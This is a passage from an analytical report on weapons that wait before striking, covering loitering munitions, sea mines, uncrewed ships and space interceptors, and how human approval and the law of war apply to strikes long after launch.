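That delay includes the time it takes to understand what has gone wrong. Scharre cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where trained operators were at the controls throughout but took 2 hours and 20 minutes to discover that a pressure valve had stuck open. The people responsible for a field of waiting weapons would start with less information. A faulty weapon may show no sign of the fault before it strikes, and the people who could interpret a strange report may have left.

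A person on the loop therefore does not provide complete protection. As with the Phalanx gun, a supervisor may only be able to limit the damage. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), likewise suggests that teams of humans and machines would not be enough by themselves to prevent unintended harm.

Scharre defines failure as behaviour that doesn't match the operator's intention, but he doesn't say whether he means the intention at launch or the present one. The difference hardly matters for a missile, but a weapon that sinks a warship a week after a ceasefire does what its crew intended when they released it and the opposite of what their government now wants. His worry about drones that start wars suggests that the present intention should count. On that reading, people can lose control of a weapon that has no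 fault, because they have changed their minds and can't change its instructions.

### Where, when and against whom?

Scharre reasons mainly from imagined failures. Bode and Watts (2023) reach a similar conclusion from existing weapons in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, which examines 24 types of loitering munition and their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They conclude that as sensor-guided munitions have come to search larger areas for longer, it appears to have become harder to predict where, when and against whom they will use force.

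The researcher Arthur Holland Michel separates two kinds of predictability. A weapon is technically predictable if it performs as it did in tests. It is operationally predictable if people can anticipate what it will do on a particular mission, which also depends on what it encounters there. A technically predictable weapon may therefore still be operationally unpredictable. Its crew may know exactly how it responds to a certain radar signal but not whether the next such signal will come from an army base or from a vehicle parked beside a clinic.

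If the objects that could trigger a weapon are evenly spread and keep arriving, doubling both the area it covers and the time it operates quadruples the expected number of encounters. Article 36, a British campaign group that Bode and Watts quote, concludes that a weapon operating independently over a larger area and for longer is less predictable and therefore under less human control.

This is logically convincing, but Bode and Watts did not measure it. They relied on the same open sources as their catalogue, so they were right to write "appears". These munitions also have an endurance of only minutes or hours. Nobody has comparable evidence about mobile weapons that search for weeks, so any conclusion about them relies on the reasoning above rather than on a record of accidents.

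The crew that lays a fixed weapon knows to within metres where it will strike but may be wrong by years about when. The location is less certain with a loitering munition, whose crew knows that it will strike the same day or not at all but not which of several towns it will be near. Kayser and Pletsch explain that older automatic guns for missile defence caused less concern because they stayed in one place, stood next to their users and fired only at simple targets such as incoming projectiles. A weapon left on the seabed also stays in one place, but it has no user nearby who can see that the surroundings have changed and switch it off.

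### When does a long wait add little risk?

A long wait is not always dangerous. If a weapon in deep water responds only to submarines, and civilian vessels have no reason to enter the area, almost everything that could trigger it is military and will remain so. Scharre thought in 2016 that autonomous weapons could probably already be lawful in limited situations of this kind, with no civilians and with military vehicles as targets, if their users restricted them enough in time and space.

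SIPRI accepts much of the same reasoning. When activating a weapon, the user may sometimes reasonably assume that everything matching its target description will be a lawful target. The description must cover only things that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles, and the user must be reasonably certain that this will stay true while the weapon operates. A description that included bridges would be too broad, because a bridge is a military objective only while an army needs it.

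The first calculation supports this view. If objects that the weapon should not attack pass it once every 100 days instead of twice a day, the chance of a wrongful strike over two years falls from 77 per cent to 0.7 per cent. Cutting the traffic by a factor of 200 lowers the risk as much as shortening the wait from two years to less than four days. A rule that limited only the length of the wait would allow a weapon to spend three days in a busy harbour but not a month in an empty sea, although the harbour might be far more dangerous.

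The experts in Bruun's exercise also gave the target and the surroundings more weight than the length of the flight. Most of them tolerated an anti-tank munition that could search an area without civilians for two hours with no communications link. One of their main reasons was that they could presume a tank would remain a lawful target throughout the attack. When the targets were pick-up trucks used for military purposes, and civilians might be present, more than half thought that armed forces should never use an autonomous weapon against them. They split evenly over a munition that would search for only 20 minutes but attack soldiers in trenches, partly because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment. Most participants were lawyers, and the weapons were hypothetical, but the results make it hard to argue that duration matters most.

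The argument from "always military" is weaker for a weapon that waits two years than for one that waits two hours. A tank will still be a tank in two years, but it may belong to a different army, or the war may be over. Civilians may also have moved into an area that had none when it was assessed. In their strongest form, the two conditions reduce the number of encounters and make it less likely that a mistake will kill a civilian. They do little about ceasefires, because although somebody will certainly know that the war has ended, that person still needs a way to stop the weapon.

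### A waiting weapon leaves time to ask

A lack of time justifies automatic missile defence, but it is a much weaker reason to leave people out of the decision when a weapon has been waiting for three weeks. Even if the final seconds are too short for a person to decide, the weapon's owners have had three weeks to reconsider whether it should still be there.

A long flight can leave the launch decision out of date, but it can also give people more time to judge a particular target. Bode and Watts cite a study by Holland Michel and Dan Gettinger in which a key feature of loitering munitions is that they give soldiers more time to decide when and what to strike. If the target stays put and the view is unclear, the munition can wait for a better one, whereas a missile with thirty seconds of fuel left can only strike or miss.

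When Scharre's imaginary drone finds a radar, it sends its controllers the location and perhaps an image of the target and its surroundings, and it attacks only after they approve. He writes that this would need relatively little bandwidth. A single picture and a short answer are much easier to transmit than the continuous video and steering commands that a remotely piloted aircraft needs.

Jamming also becomes a weaker reason to leave people out of the decision as the wait grows longer. Ten minutes of jamming can cut off a missile for its whole flight, but a weapon that waits for a month could miss many messages and still receive the one that matters, unless the enemy jams it constantly or it lies where radio waves don't reach. The need to stay hidden is a stronger reason, because a weapon that transmits may reveal its position, but it can still receive an order to stop without transmitting.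 The case for leaving people out of a long mission therefore has to rest on why that particular weapon is hard to reach, not on speed in general.

### A long wait that ends in seconds

The argument that a long wait leaves time for a human decision is weakest when the wait ends in a very short decision window. Suppose that a weapon has guarded a strait for 200 days when a fast missile boat comes out from behind a headland. The boat will be within reach for 40 seconds, but sending an image to a person and getting an answer takes three minutes. The answer would arrive too late, however long the weapon had been waiting.

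But people can answer questions about the general situation in advance, such as whether the war is still going on, whether the strait is still closed to civilian ships and whether missile boats are still targets. They cannot tell whether an object really is a missile boat, or whether there is a ferry next to it, until it appears.

After 200 days without any check, the calculated probability that the launch judgement is out of date is 96 per cent. If people confirm the general situation every day, and can stop the weapon when it changes, that probability never exceeds about 1.7 per cent. The probability that the weapon has mistaken some other vessel for a target is 33 per cent after 200 days, with or without the daily check, because the check does not identify the individual vessels the weapon encounters.

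With a faster link, an operator could have the 40 seconds and a button, but Scharre's comparison with a self-driving car suggests that this might not help much. A steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger at motorway speed only "the illusion of control", while the same wheel in a slow car with an alert driver is a real safeguard. An operator who has watched an empty screen for 200 days is closer to the inattentive passenger. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper addressed to the US Congress, argues that current AI is most dangerously fragile, and operators are most inclined to trust it, in the same conditions that make autonomy useful. ARI wants the law to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal engagements. That is a reasonable response, but it would do little to reduce the danger if an operator could meet the requirement by pressing a button after a few seconds.

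Many experts in Bruun's exercise held that control means being able to supervise and cancel an attack up to the "last minute". Others replied that the law requires users to exercise judgement about the situation, which they can do without constant supervision. The case of the strait suggests that both groups are partly right. People can keep their judgement of the general situation up to date without watching every second, but they still won't know whether the next boat is a ferry.

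If the strait is busy, a one-in-three chance of hitting the wrong vessel is far too high, so the weapon should not strike without a person's approval. Its owners have to accept that some missile boats will get through as a result. If the strait is closed and only one other vessel strays into it every 100 days, the chance of misidentification over the same 200 days is 0.2 per cent. A decision at launch and a regular check on the general situation might be enough in that case, even though nobody sees the boat before the weapon strikes it. If nobody can reach the weapon during those 200 days, only a limit that the crew set before they left can stop it from acting on a judgement that no longer holds.

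## Which weapons already wait, and who decides when they strike?

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that wait before they strike. With some, an operator approves the strike at the end of the wait, while with others nobody can intervene after launch. The table lists the main cases, roughly from the shortest wait to the longest. Its last column matters because most public information about these weapons comes from the companies that sell them or from armies at war.

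| Weapon | How long it can wait | Target | Link after launch | Who approves the strike | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 drone | Under an hour | People and vehicles | Yes | An operator, according to its maker; perhaps nobody in Libya in 2020 | Disputed |
| Harpy | Up to 9 hours | Radars | None in the basic version | Nobody | Maker's claim; autonomous use unconfirmed |
| Harop | Up to 9 hours | Radars and vehicles | Two-way, with video | An operator | Maker's claim; some analysts think it can also attack alone |
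| Ambush drones in Ukraine | Unknown, probably hours | Vehicles and soldiers | Yes, in most accounts | An operator, in most accounts | Soldiers' statements and videos |
| Armed uncrewed ships | Days to weeks | Ships, aircraft and targets on land | Yes | An operator on shore, for Ukraine's boats | Statements by navies and intelligence services |
| CAPTOR sea mine | Open-ended | Submarines | None | Nobody | Published descriptions of the design |
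| Iranian sea mines | Months | Ships | None reported | Nobody | Mostly statements by US officials |
| Space-based interceptors | Years | Missiles in flight | Constant | Adjustable, from a person to software | Officials' statements about a weapon that does not exist yet |

### The Harpy and the Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries began work on the Harpy in the 1980s, when a radar crew could escape an ordinary anti-radar missile by switching off its transmitter. Armada International explains that a loitering weapon such as the Harpy defeats this tactic because it can wait for the crew to switch the radar on again. Even a Harpy that never strikes may be useful, since the enemy cannot safely use its radars while one is overhead.

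Nobody approves a Harpy's strike after launch. Watts and Bode list Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users. Taiwan has developed a very similar drone, the Chien Hsiang, although its officials call the resemblance a coincidence. Taiwan planned to build 104 of these drones, which can fly for five hours. The officials say that if a radar goes silent, the drone can loiter for another 500 kilometres in case the signal returns.

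A newer version, the Harpy NG, flies for longer and recognises more radar frequencies, so it will probably encounter more signals. But before launch, its crew can program it to attack a second target, or to ditch in a chosen area, if it doesn't find the first. The maker has also developed a data link that lets people designate targets for the Harpy remotely.

Azerbaijan used the Harop, whose operator sees live video, against Armenia in 2020. According to Armada International, the Harops destroyed air defences first and then attacked tanks and other heavy equipment. Tanks do not emit a radar signal for a seeker to follow, so somebody had to find them on the video.

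The smaller Mini Harpy can reportedly attack by itself when it homes on a radar signal, but an operator guides it when it uses its camera. This suggests that the camera mode has an operator partly because software could match a radar signal reliably but could not recognise a vehicle well enough. If so, better image recognition would remove one reason for involving a person, no matter how long ago someone decided to launch the weapon.

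People often cite the Harpy as proof that autonomous weapons already exist. ARI lists munitions of its class among weapons already in the field that can attack without a person triggering each shot. Bode and Watts are more cautious, saying it remains unclear whether any armed force has fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode. The two statements are compatible because a weapon can be capable of attacking autonomously even if no armed force has fielded it in that mode.

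Armada International calls comparing loitering munitions to landmines too simple, because operators can recall these munitions or call off an attack until the final strike. That objection holds for the Harop but not for a Harpy without a link to an operator, which is much more like a mine, except that its wait ends the same day.

### A catalogue of 24 loitering munitions

Bode and Watts's catalogue is the broadest public survey used in this report of how people and machines divide the work in such weapons. It covers 24 munitions that at least 16 states have acquired. Three attack radars, eight attack armoured vehicles and thirteen attack people. The sample is incomplete, as earlier research had found manufacturers in up to 24 states.

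The two researchers recorded each weapon's endurance, sensors, users and history, along with what they could find about autonomous flight, autonomous attack and human control. They wrote "No Data Available" where their open sources had no information. They did not know the rules of engagement that crews follow.

They found that makers advertise most of the 24 weapons as having a human in the loop, with an operator who can also call off a strike. They found references to artificial intelligence for only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. They last checked their sources in January 2023, so that count is now old.

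Bode and Watts doubt that the operator's approval always gives real control. They argue that reliance on sensors has already reduced the quality of human judgement in particular strikes, and that control may become "more nominal than meaningful". They may well be right, because an operator who sees only what the software has picked out may find it hard to disagree. Testing the claim would require records of how often operators refuse a target, how long they look at it and how often they are wrong. A catalogue of brochures does not contain such records, and armies do not usually publish them.

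The catalogue is better evidence about targets. Early loitering munitions attacked radars, but more than half of the weapons in this sample attack people, and a decision to launch against people can be out of date within minutes.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a drone attacked people without human approval concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. Armada International places the Kargu in a class of drones that can fly for 15 to 45 minutes.

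In 2020 Libya's government, with Turkish support, drove the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar back from around Tripoli. The United Nations panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya reported in March 2021 that drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel said the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

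The panel did not say that a machine had hunted people by itself, though newspapers around the world reported this as perhaps the first such case. The phrase "drones or lethal autonomous weapons" does not specify which of them hit whom, and "remotely engaged" could describe an operator at the controls. A drone that can attack without a link to an operator may still have had one throughout. The panel did not attribute any particular death to a Kargu-2 or explain how it knew which mode the crews had used.

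The head of STM, the company that makes the drone, later told the newspaper Nikkei that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and STM's publicity had emphasized the drone's autonomous features. An autonomous attack in Libya is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that it happened. The wreckage alone could not show whether the attack was autonomous or operator-controlled, because a drone looks much the same after either.

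### Drones that lie in ambush in Ukraine

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides now land small drones and leave them on the ground until a target appears. Most are FPV (first-person-view) drones, which an operator steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Soldiers call the waiting drones "sleepers" or, in Russian, *zhduny*, roughly "those who wait".

In Лента.ру's *На передовой рассказали о новой засадной тактике украинских БПЛА* (2026), an interview on a Russian news site, a Russian artillery soldier explains why Ukrainian drone operators now set ambushes. He says drones used to look for groups of soldiers from the air, but both armies now have more jammers, anti-drone weapons and observation posts. Operators therefore fly a drone unnoticed to a road or a dugout, land it and wait. The Russians do this too, he says, but noticeably less often. A Russian drone commander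 confirms in NEWS.ru's *Командир рассказал о тактике засад дронов против ВСУ* that his own unit uses the tactic.

In most of the accounts, a person triggers the attack. Charter97's *ВСУ показали, как поймали российских военных в ловушку* (2026) describes a Ukrainian video in which a reconnaissance drone spots a Russian vehicle, and a second drone then takes off from the ground and hits it. The people in the vehicle have only a few seconds to react, but the operator may have much longer to decide, because the reconnaissance drone can follow the vehicle for minutes before it comes within the second drone's reach. On the Russian side, Савенко (2026), in *ВСУ развесили дроны-ловушки на проводах и крышах*, likewise writes that the waiting drones stay still until they receive a command to attack. She describes footage of drones on electricity pylons, and of more than ten on the roof of a damaged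 school, but says the pylon footage cannot show how common the tactic is.

*«Лежат в засаде»* (2026), an article in the Russian tabloid Life.ru, reports that some drones lying on roads, apparently shot down, explode when a person or vehicle comes near. It quotes a military commentator who sees this as a new Ukrainian tactic. If a sensor sets off the explosion, the drone has become a mine, and nobody approves the strike. But an operator watching through the camera could produce the same effect. The claim comes from one side's press and has no technical evidence, so for now it is only a reason to examine such drones when soldiers recover them.

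None of the soldiers says how long the drones wait, but a rough estimate is possible with invented but plausible numbers. Suppose a drone has a 100 watt-hour battery and uses 400 watts in flight, enough for 15 minutes in the air. On the ground its motors are off, and the camera and radio might use 5 watts. If the crew keeps half the battery for flying, the other half lasts 10 hours. If the camera is off and only a small receiver is on, using half a watt, it lasts 100 hours, or about four days. Cold weather would shorten both times.

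A drone that can fly for only a quarter of an hour may be a threat for days if it lands and waits. Limits on flight time would not address this threat, since the drone spends nearly all of its mission on the ground. The operator does not have to watch it all that time, because a reconnaissance drone can. The person who orders the attack may therefore come from a later shift and know little about why the drone is there or which civilians use the road.

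Waiting drones are also vulnerable. The Ukrainian news site Censor.NET describes in *Ukrainian ground drone guns down Russian FPV "sleeper drone" lying in wait* how the operator of a ground robot noticed a Russian drone on a road and destroyed it with the robot's machine gun. People also made the decisions remotely in that case.

### Uncrewed ships and submarines

Armed uncrewed ships could extend the wait to weeks. Unlike a loitering munition, such a ship can survive its first attack and may carry more weapons, so an outdated order could lead to several strikes.

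Ukraine has the most combat experience with such vessels. Its Magura boats have sunk and damaged Russian warships in the Black Sea, and in May 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said they had also shot down Russian fighter aircraft with missiles. Operators on shore steer the boats using cameras and satellite links. The boats can lie in wait at sea while the operators search for targets and decide whether to attack, but this human control lasts only as long as the link works.

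The US Navy has planned for larger ships that would carry anti-ship and land-attack missiles. The Congressional Research Service wrote that these ships could operate with people in the loop, or semi-autonomously with people on the loop. It is unclear from this wording what a person "on the loop" would supervise. They might supervise only the ship's steering, while a separate officer approves each missile, or they might supervise the missiles as well. In 2021 one of the Navy's uncrewed test ships, the Ranger, launched an SM-6 missile from a container on its deck. The launch showed that the hardware works, but not who would have the authority to fire in a war.

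Large uncrewed submarines are harder to supervise because radio signals hardly penetrate seawater. The US Navy's Orca, built by Boeing, is about as long as two buses and can cross an ocean. The Navy wanted it first of all to lay mines. The submarine may travel for weeks after its crew on land sends it out, and the mines it lays may then wait for months. When a mine strikes, the last human decision could therefore date from weeks before the mine was laid.

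### Mines that release a torpedo

An ordinary sea mine explodes where it lies. The American CAPTOR (short for "encapsulated torpedo"), which entered service around 1979, instead held a torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water. The Navy retired it in the early 2000s and has since planned a successor called Hammerhead, which would carry a newer torpedo and could be laid by the Orca.

The CAPTOR first listened for engines and propellers without sending out any signal. Its electronics had to distinguish submarines from surface ships, which it ignored. Once it had classified a sound as a submarine, it used active sonar to find the range. If the submarine was close enough, the capsule released the torpedo, which searched for the target with its own sonar.

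The design keeps most civilian traffic out of danger, because hardly any civilian vessels are large submarines, but it is much less effective at distinguishing friendly submarines from enemy ones. Sound can reveal a submarine's class if the navy has a good recording of it, but several countries may operate the same class. Russia, China, India and Iran all have Russian-built Kilo-class submarines. Even if a mine could identify a Kilo perfectly, that would not establish which country owned it or whether that country was at war.

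The torpedo adds a further uncertainty. It can travel several kilometres and has to find the target again after release. If another submarine is nearby, the torpedo may home on that one. The mine's classification and the torpedo's final choice are therefore two separate decisions by software, and nobody can stop either. The crew that lays the mine has to prevent a mistake through its choice of place and through any settings that limit how long the mine stays active. (Treaties restrict some mines in this respect, and a few land munitions, such as the American Spider, ask an operator before they fire.)

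Technical limits, and not only secrecy or enemy jamming, help explain why people had no further say. Engineers in the 1970s had no practical way to send an officer a picture of a submarine from the deep sea, and only a sound would have been available anyway. A simple order to switch off would have required much less, but it would still have needed an acoustic or other link to every capsule.

### Iran's mines in the Strait of Hormuz

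The Strait of Hormuz is the clearest recent test of what happens to waiting weapons when a government changes its decision. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran mined the strait. The Indian Express' *Iran’s untraced mines in Strait of Hormuz* describes the kinds of mines Iran had. Contact mines explode when a ship touches them. Influence mines lie on the seabed or float below the surface and react to a ship's magnetism, noise or pressure. People can also detonate some mines by remote control. The United States estimated Iran's total stock, including mines it had not laid, at 5,000 to 6,000.

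After a ceasefire in April, Iran's foreign minister said that ships could pass "with due consideration of technical limitations". American officials told the New York Times they thought he meant that Iran could not find all the mines it had laid and lacked the means to remove them. If the officials were right, the Iranian government wanted to let ships through, at least for the moment, but its own mines prevented it.

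Within hours, Iran closed the strait again in response to Israeli strikes on Lebanon, so the mines once more served its policy. The account of Iran's difficulties also comes from enemy officials. Even so, the case shows how owners can lose a choice once they have deployed a waiting weapon. Iran could announce a new policy and reverse it the same day, but neither announcement could change how the mines worked.

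Iran could lay mines quickly from small fast boats, but removing them took much longer. The US military began preparing to clear the Strait of Hormuz on 11 April. According to PortNews' *US Navy clears all mines from international waters in Strait of Hormuz*, underwater drones surveyed the area for several months and found more than 100 objects that might be mines. In late August President Trump announced that the Navy had removed or detonated all mines in international waters there. However, Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*, notes that the responsible admiral claimed only that his forces had cleared the recognised shipping lanes. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which issues warnings to shipping, still saw a danger from drifting or uncharted mines in and near those lanes.

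A crew usually knows where a mine will strike, though not when. Once a mine breaks loose and drifts, the crew knows neither, and a chart of the minefield no longer shows where the mine is.

It is less clear whether any ship has hit one of these mines since August. Shafaq News' *Iran* (2026) reports that on 2 November the Iranian navy said a tanker had struck a mine in a "restricted and unsafe" area east of the strait. Five days earlier, US Central Command had said that the main routes were clear and had rejected Iranian reports of mine strikes. Arab News' *Iran says oil tanker hit mine and caught fire* reports another such claim from Iran, and adds that Iran has also been targeting vessels that pass without its permission. Iran therefore has a reason to blame mines for fires on ships that stray from its approved routes, just as the United States has a reason to deny that any mines are left.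 Both accounts could be true, since Central Command spoke only of the main routes.

The mines probably outlasted Iran's ability to withdraw them. It is doubtful that they also outlasted its decision to close the strait, because Iran reversed that decision for only a few hours. Stronger evidence would be a confirmed case of a ship hitting a mine after the government that laid it had permanently given up the closure, but there is no such case from Hormuz yet.

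### Interceptors in orbit

Space-based interceptors may combine the longest wait with the least time to decide. Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, may include interceptors that orbit the Earth for years and then have minutes or less to hit a missile. The US Space Force has signed agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies to build prototypes, and it wants a demonstration in 2028. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the $185 billion programme, will not produce the interceptors if they prove unaffordable or impossible to build in large numbers.

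They would attack a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are burning and before it can release decoys. *The "Golden Dome"*, a contribution in the American Physical Society's meeting archive, gives the typical boost phase of a solid-fuel intercontinental missile as about 170 seconds, and adds that a missile aimed at an American city would not need to burn that long. In that period, an expert told Scientific American, people have to notice the launch, recognise it as a threat and decide to intercept it.

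Suppose satellites take 45 seconds to detect the launch and work out the missile's path, and the nearest interceptor then takes 100 seconds to reach the missile. These invented figures leave 25 of the 170 seconds for a decision. If the missile stopped burning 30 seconds early, there would be no time left, even for software. A trained officer might be able to approve one interceptor in 25 seconds, but not a hundred of them against a hundred missiles.

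In August 2026 Guetlein said that operators should be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. The following month he said that the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerated. Others have pushed harder for speed. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, wants a network that can respond in milliseconds. A year earlier, an AI director at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton had told Defense One (2025) that people should move from being in the loop to a more supervisory role. His company has since become one of the 12 with a contract for interceptor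 prototypes.

Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but ask who would decide to give the system more autonomy. Somebody has to judge when the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take by itself, and what it should do with an object that might be either a launch or debris. An enemy might also learn what prompts the Americans to increase the system's autonomy. Gopalaswamy and Dant want people to write these rules in advance and practise them. Their model is Israel's civil defence command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without human approval, under rules that people have rehearsed against thousands of real launches.

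The comparison with warning systems is useful, but the rules for interceptors would have to be much stricter, because a false interception could destroy another country's space rocket, while a false warning sends people to a shelter for nothing.

A surprise attack begins in peacetime, when the dial would be set to wait for a person. If that person takes longer than the decision window, the interceptors will launch too late to stop the first missiles. Commanders who fear such an attack will therefore want some automation even on a quiet day. They will want more in a crisis, which is also when a mistaken interception would be most likely to start a war. Even with a dial, people must still weigh the risk of missing the first missiles against the risk of starting a war by mistake.

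Unlike a mine, an interceptor would be in contact with its owners throughout the wait. They could change its instructions every day and switch it off after a peace agreement. Its launch into orbit would hardly count as the decision to use force. The important decision would be the owners' most recent choice of instructions, and how long ago they made it would matter far more than the satellite's age.

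### What outsiders can confirm

Makers have found it useful to advertise both autonomy and human control, and neither claim is reliable evidence of what happens in combat. A weapon may have several modes, the army that buys it may forbid one of them, and a later software update may add another. Even in the best-documented cases, such as the Ukrainian ambush videos, an outsider can see that a scout drone found the target and a second drone struck it, but not who gave which command.

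The missing evidence is a record of messages between the operator and the weapon. It would show whether an approval came before the strike, how long the operator took, and what the operator could see. Armies hold such records, when they exist, and have good military reasons to keep them secret. Outside investigators usually have to work from wreckage, videos and statements by people with a stake in the answer.

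On the available evidence, the amount of human control depends less on how long a weapon waits than on its sensors and communications link. Operators approve strikes by drones that can send back camera images. Nobody approves strikes by weapons that detect a target from its radio signals or noise, or by weapons that no message can reach. As a result, sea mines, which wait the longest of the weapons here that are already in use, also have the least human involvement after launch. If decisions become less reliable as they age, the weapons that wait longest should have the most human involvement.

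## Does the law of war require a human decision after launch, and whose?

Apart from the treaties on mines, the law of war has no rules written for autonomous weapons, and it does not expressly require a human decision after launch. But some of its duties continue during an attack. Lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack, and therefore about whether someone who activates a weapon for a year can meet all those duties on the first day.

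Three principles govern attacks:

- Distinction: attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they should expect is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to check their targets, to choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians, and to stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

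### The rules that bear on time

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition does not limit how long an attack can last or how many strikes it can include.

Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians "in the conduct of military operations". An operation is broader than an attack, so a force with an armed weapon on patrol owes this care every day, even if the weapon has not fired for months. However, the article doesn't require specific steps, such as approving the patrol again each week.

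Article 57(2)(a) more specifically requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, choose suitable means and refrain from disproportionate attacks. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The drafters did not specify who has to stop it, or to whom the problem has to become apparent. The person holding a rifle fills both roles, but when a weapon has waited for nine months, the person who learns of the problem and the person who can stop the attack may be in different cities.

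These rules mainly protect civilians on land. Under Article 49(3), they cover attacks from the sea against targets on land but otherwise leave the separate rules of naval and air warfare unchanged. For naval and air operations, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths. A sea mine that sinks a ferry therefore falls mostly under naval law and custom, not the detailed duties described above.

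The Protocol binds only states that have joined it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 had joined by June 2025. China, Russia, Britain and France are parties. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. The states outside the treaty therefore include the United States, which built the CAPTOR, Israel, which built the Harpy, Turkey, which built the Kargu-2, and Iran, which mined the Strait of Hormuz.

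Those states are still bound by customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as law. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a December 2025 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats constant care and the duty to cancel as customary rules. The United States has criticised the method of the ICRC study that lists these rules, but it accepts the three principles as binding, as does Israel. The disagreement is therefore more about which precautions states must take with a waiting weapon than about whether they must take any.

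### One attack or many?

Suppose an uncrewed ship patrols an enemy coast for a year and fires by itself at mobile missile launchers on shore. If it fires all eight of its missiles, its owners may have made one attack or eight.

The argument for treating this as one attack begins with the definition of "attack", which has no time limit. States have also long viewed attacks broadly. Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom have said that they assess military advantage from the attack "as a whole", not from isolated parts of it. The US military's manual takes the same position. One could therefore argue that the commander who activated the ship decided on a single attack against the enemy's coastal missiles and met the duties of Article 57(2)(a) that day. But this stretches the states' position considerably, because they were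 explaining how to weigh military advantage, not how long a machine may act on one decision.

*Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, supports early decisions more directly. It argues that people can choose individual targets, or make "broader, more policy-like decisions" that software applies to each target. Attackers could then sometimes meet their legal duties, including the duty to cancel an attack, by relying on the weapon. A launch decision could therefore cover many engagements, provided the software could detect everything that mattered.

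The campaign group Article 36 (2016) argues that people must make a legal judgement about every attack. It accepts that one attack can include several strikes against several objects. But it says that an attack must have some limits in space, time or purpose, and that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement and some means of acting on it. The group worries that armed forces will stretch the meaning of "an attack" as their weapons become more autonomous, until a single legal judgement covers a whole campaign.

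Whether the uncrewed ship's strikes count as one attack or several can affect whether they are proportionate. Suppose that seven of its missiles destroy launchers in open country and harm no civilians, while the eighth destroys a launcher beside a block of flats and kills 30 people. If all eight strikes are one attack, the planners can weigh the 30 deaths against eight launchers. If the last strike is a separate attack, they must weigh the deaths against one launcher, and the strike could be excessive even if it would have been proportionate as part of the larger attack.

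The Protocol gives some support to the narrower view. Article 51(5)(a) prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. It doesn't mention objectives attacked months apart, but similar reasoning applies, because treating them as one would hide the harm done at one of them.

The group Article 36 does not define where one attack ends, which is a weakness in its position. It concedes that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a very narrow limit on autonomous weapons, and it asks governments to work out the details. Its *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) calls a new treaty urgently necessary.

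The ICRC treats how many attacks there are and when each one begins as separate questions, though the dispute tends to combine them. It counts each engagement of a particular person or object as an attack, but dates the start of every attack to the weapon's activation. In the example, the ship would make eight attacks, all beginning on the first day of the patrol.

This sounds odd because the enemy might not yet have built some of the launchers. The ICRC reasons that only people can make legal assessments, and that with an autonomous weapon they can make them only before activation. It concludes that they must judge every strike the weapon could make, wherever and whenever it might happen, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks commanders can do this only if they strictly limit the targets, the area, the duration and the number of strikes.

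Its reason is too strong, because a weapon that needs no human intervention after activation can still allow it. If the ship reports to its headquarters every night, an officer can reassess the patrol in March, and a decision to leave the ship active until April is a decision about the strikes it might make in those weeks. The ICRC itself wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off.

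Treating the attack as starting at activation is useful because the duty to cancel then applies throughout the patrol. If the attack started only when the ship's sensors found a launcher, that duty would apply for perhaps a few seconds, and only the vaguer duty of constant care would apply for the rest of the year.

Most of this disagreement disappears when the search is short. Suppose a drone with two missiles spends 30 minutes searching a small area for the radars of one air-defence battery that has just fired. The table compares the views on this mission and on the ship's patrol.

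| View | A 30-minute search for one battery | A one-year patrol of a coast |
|---|---|---|
| The whole deployment is one attack | One judgement at launch | One judgement at launch, with only constant care and the duty to cancel afterwards |
| ICRC: each engagement is an attack that begins at activation | The commander can realistically assess every possible strike at launch | The commander must foresee a year of changes, which is hardly possible without strict limits and supervision |
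| Article 36: people must judge each attack, which may include several strikes | Probably one attack, so one judgement | Many attacks, so many judgements |

During the half-hour search, the commander knows which battery the drone is looking for, and the battery's radars are parts of one system. The ICRC accepts that planners can assess the military advantage of strikes against such a system together. During the year-long deployment, strikes in February and November may be linked only by the weapon that carried them out.

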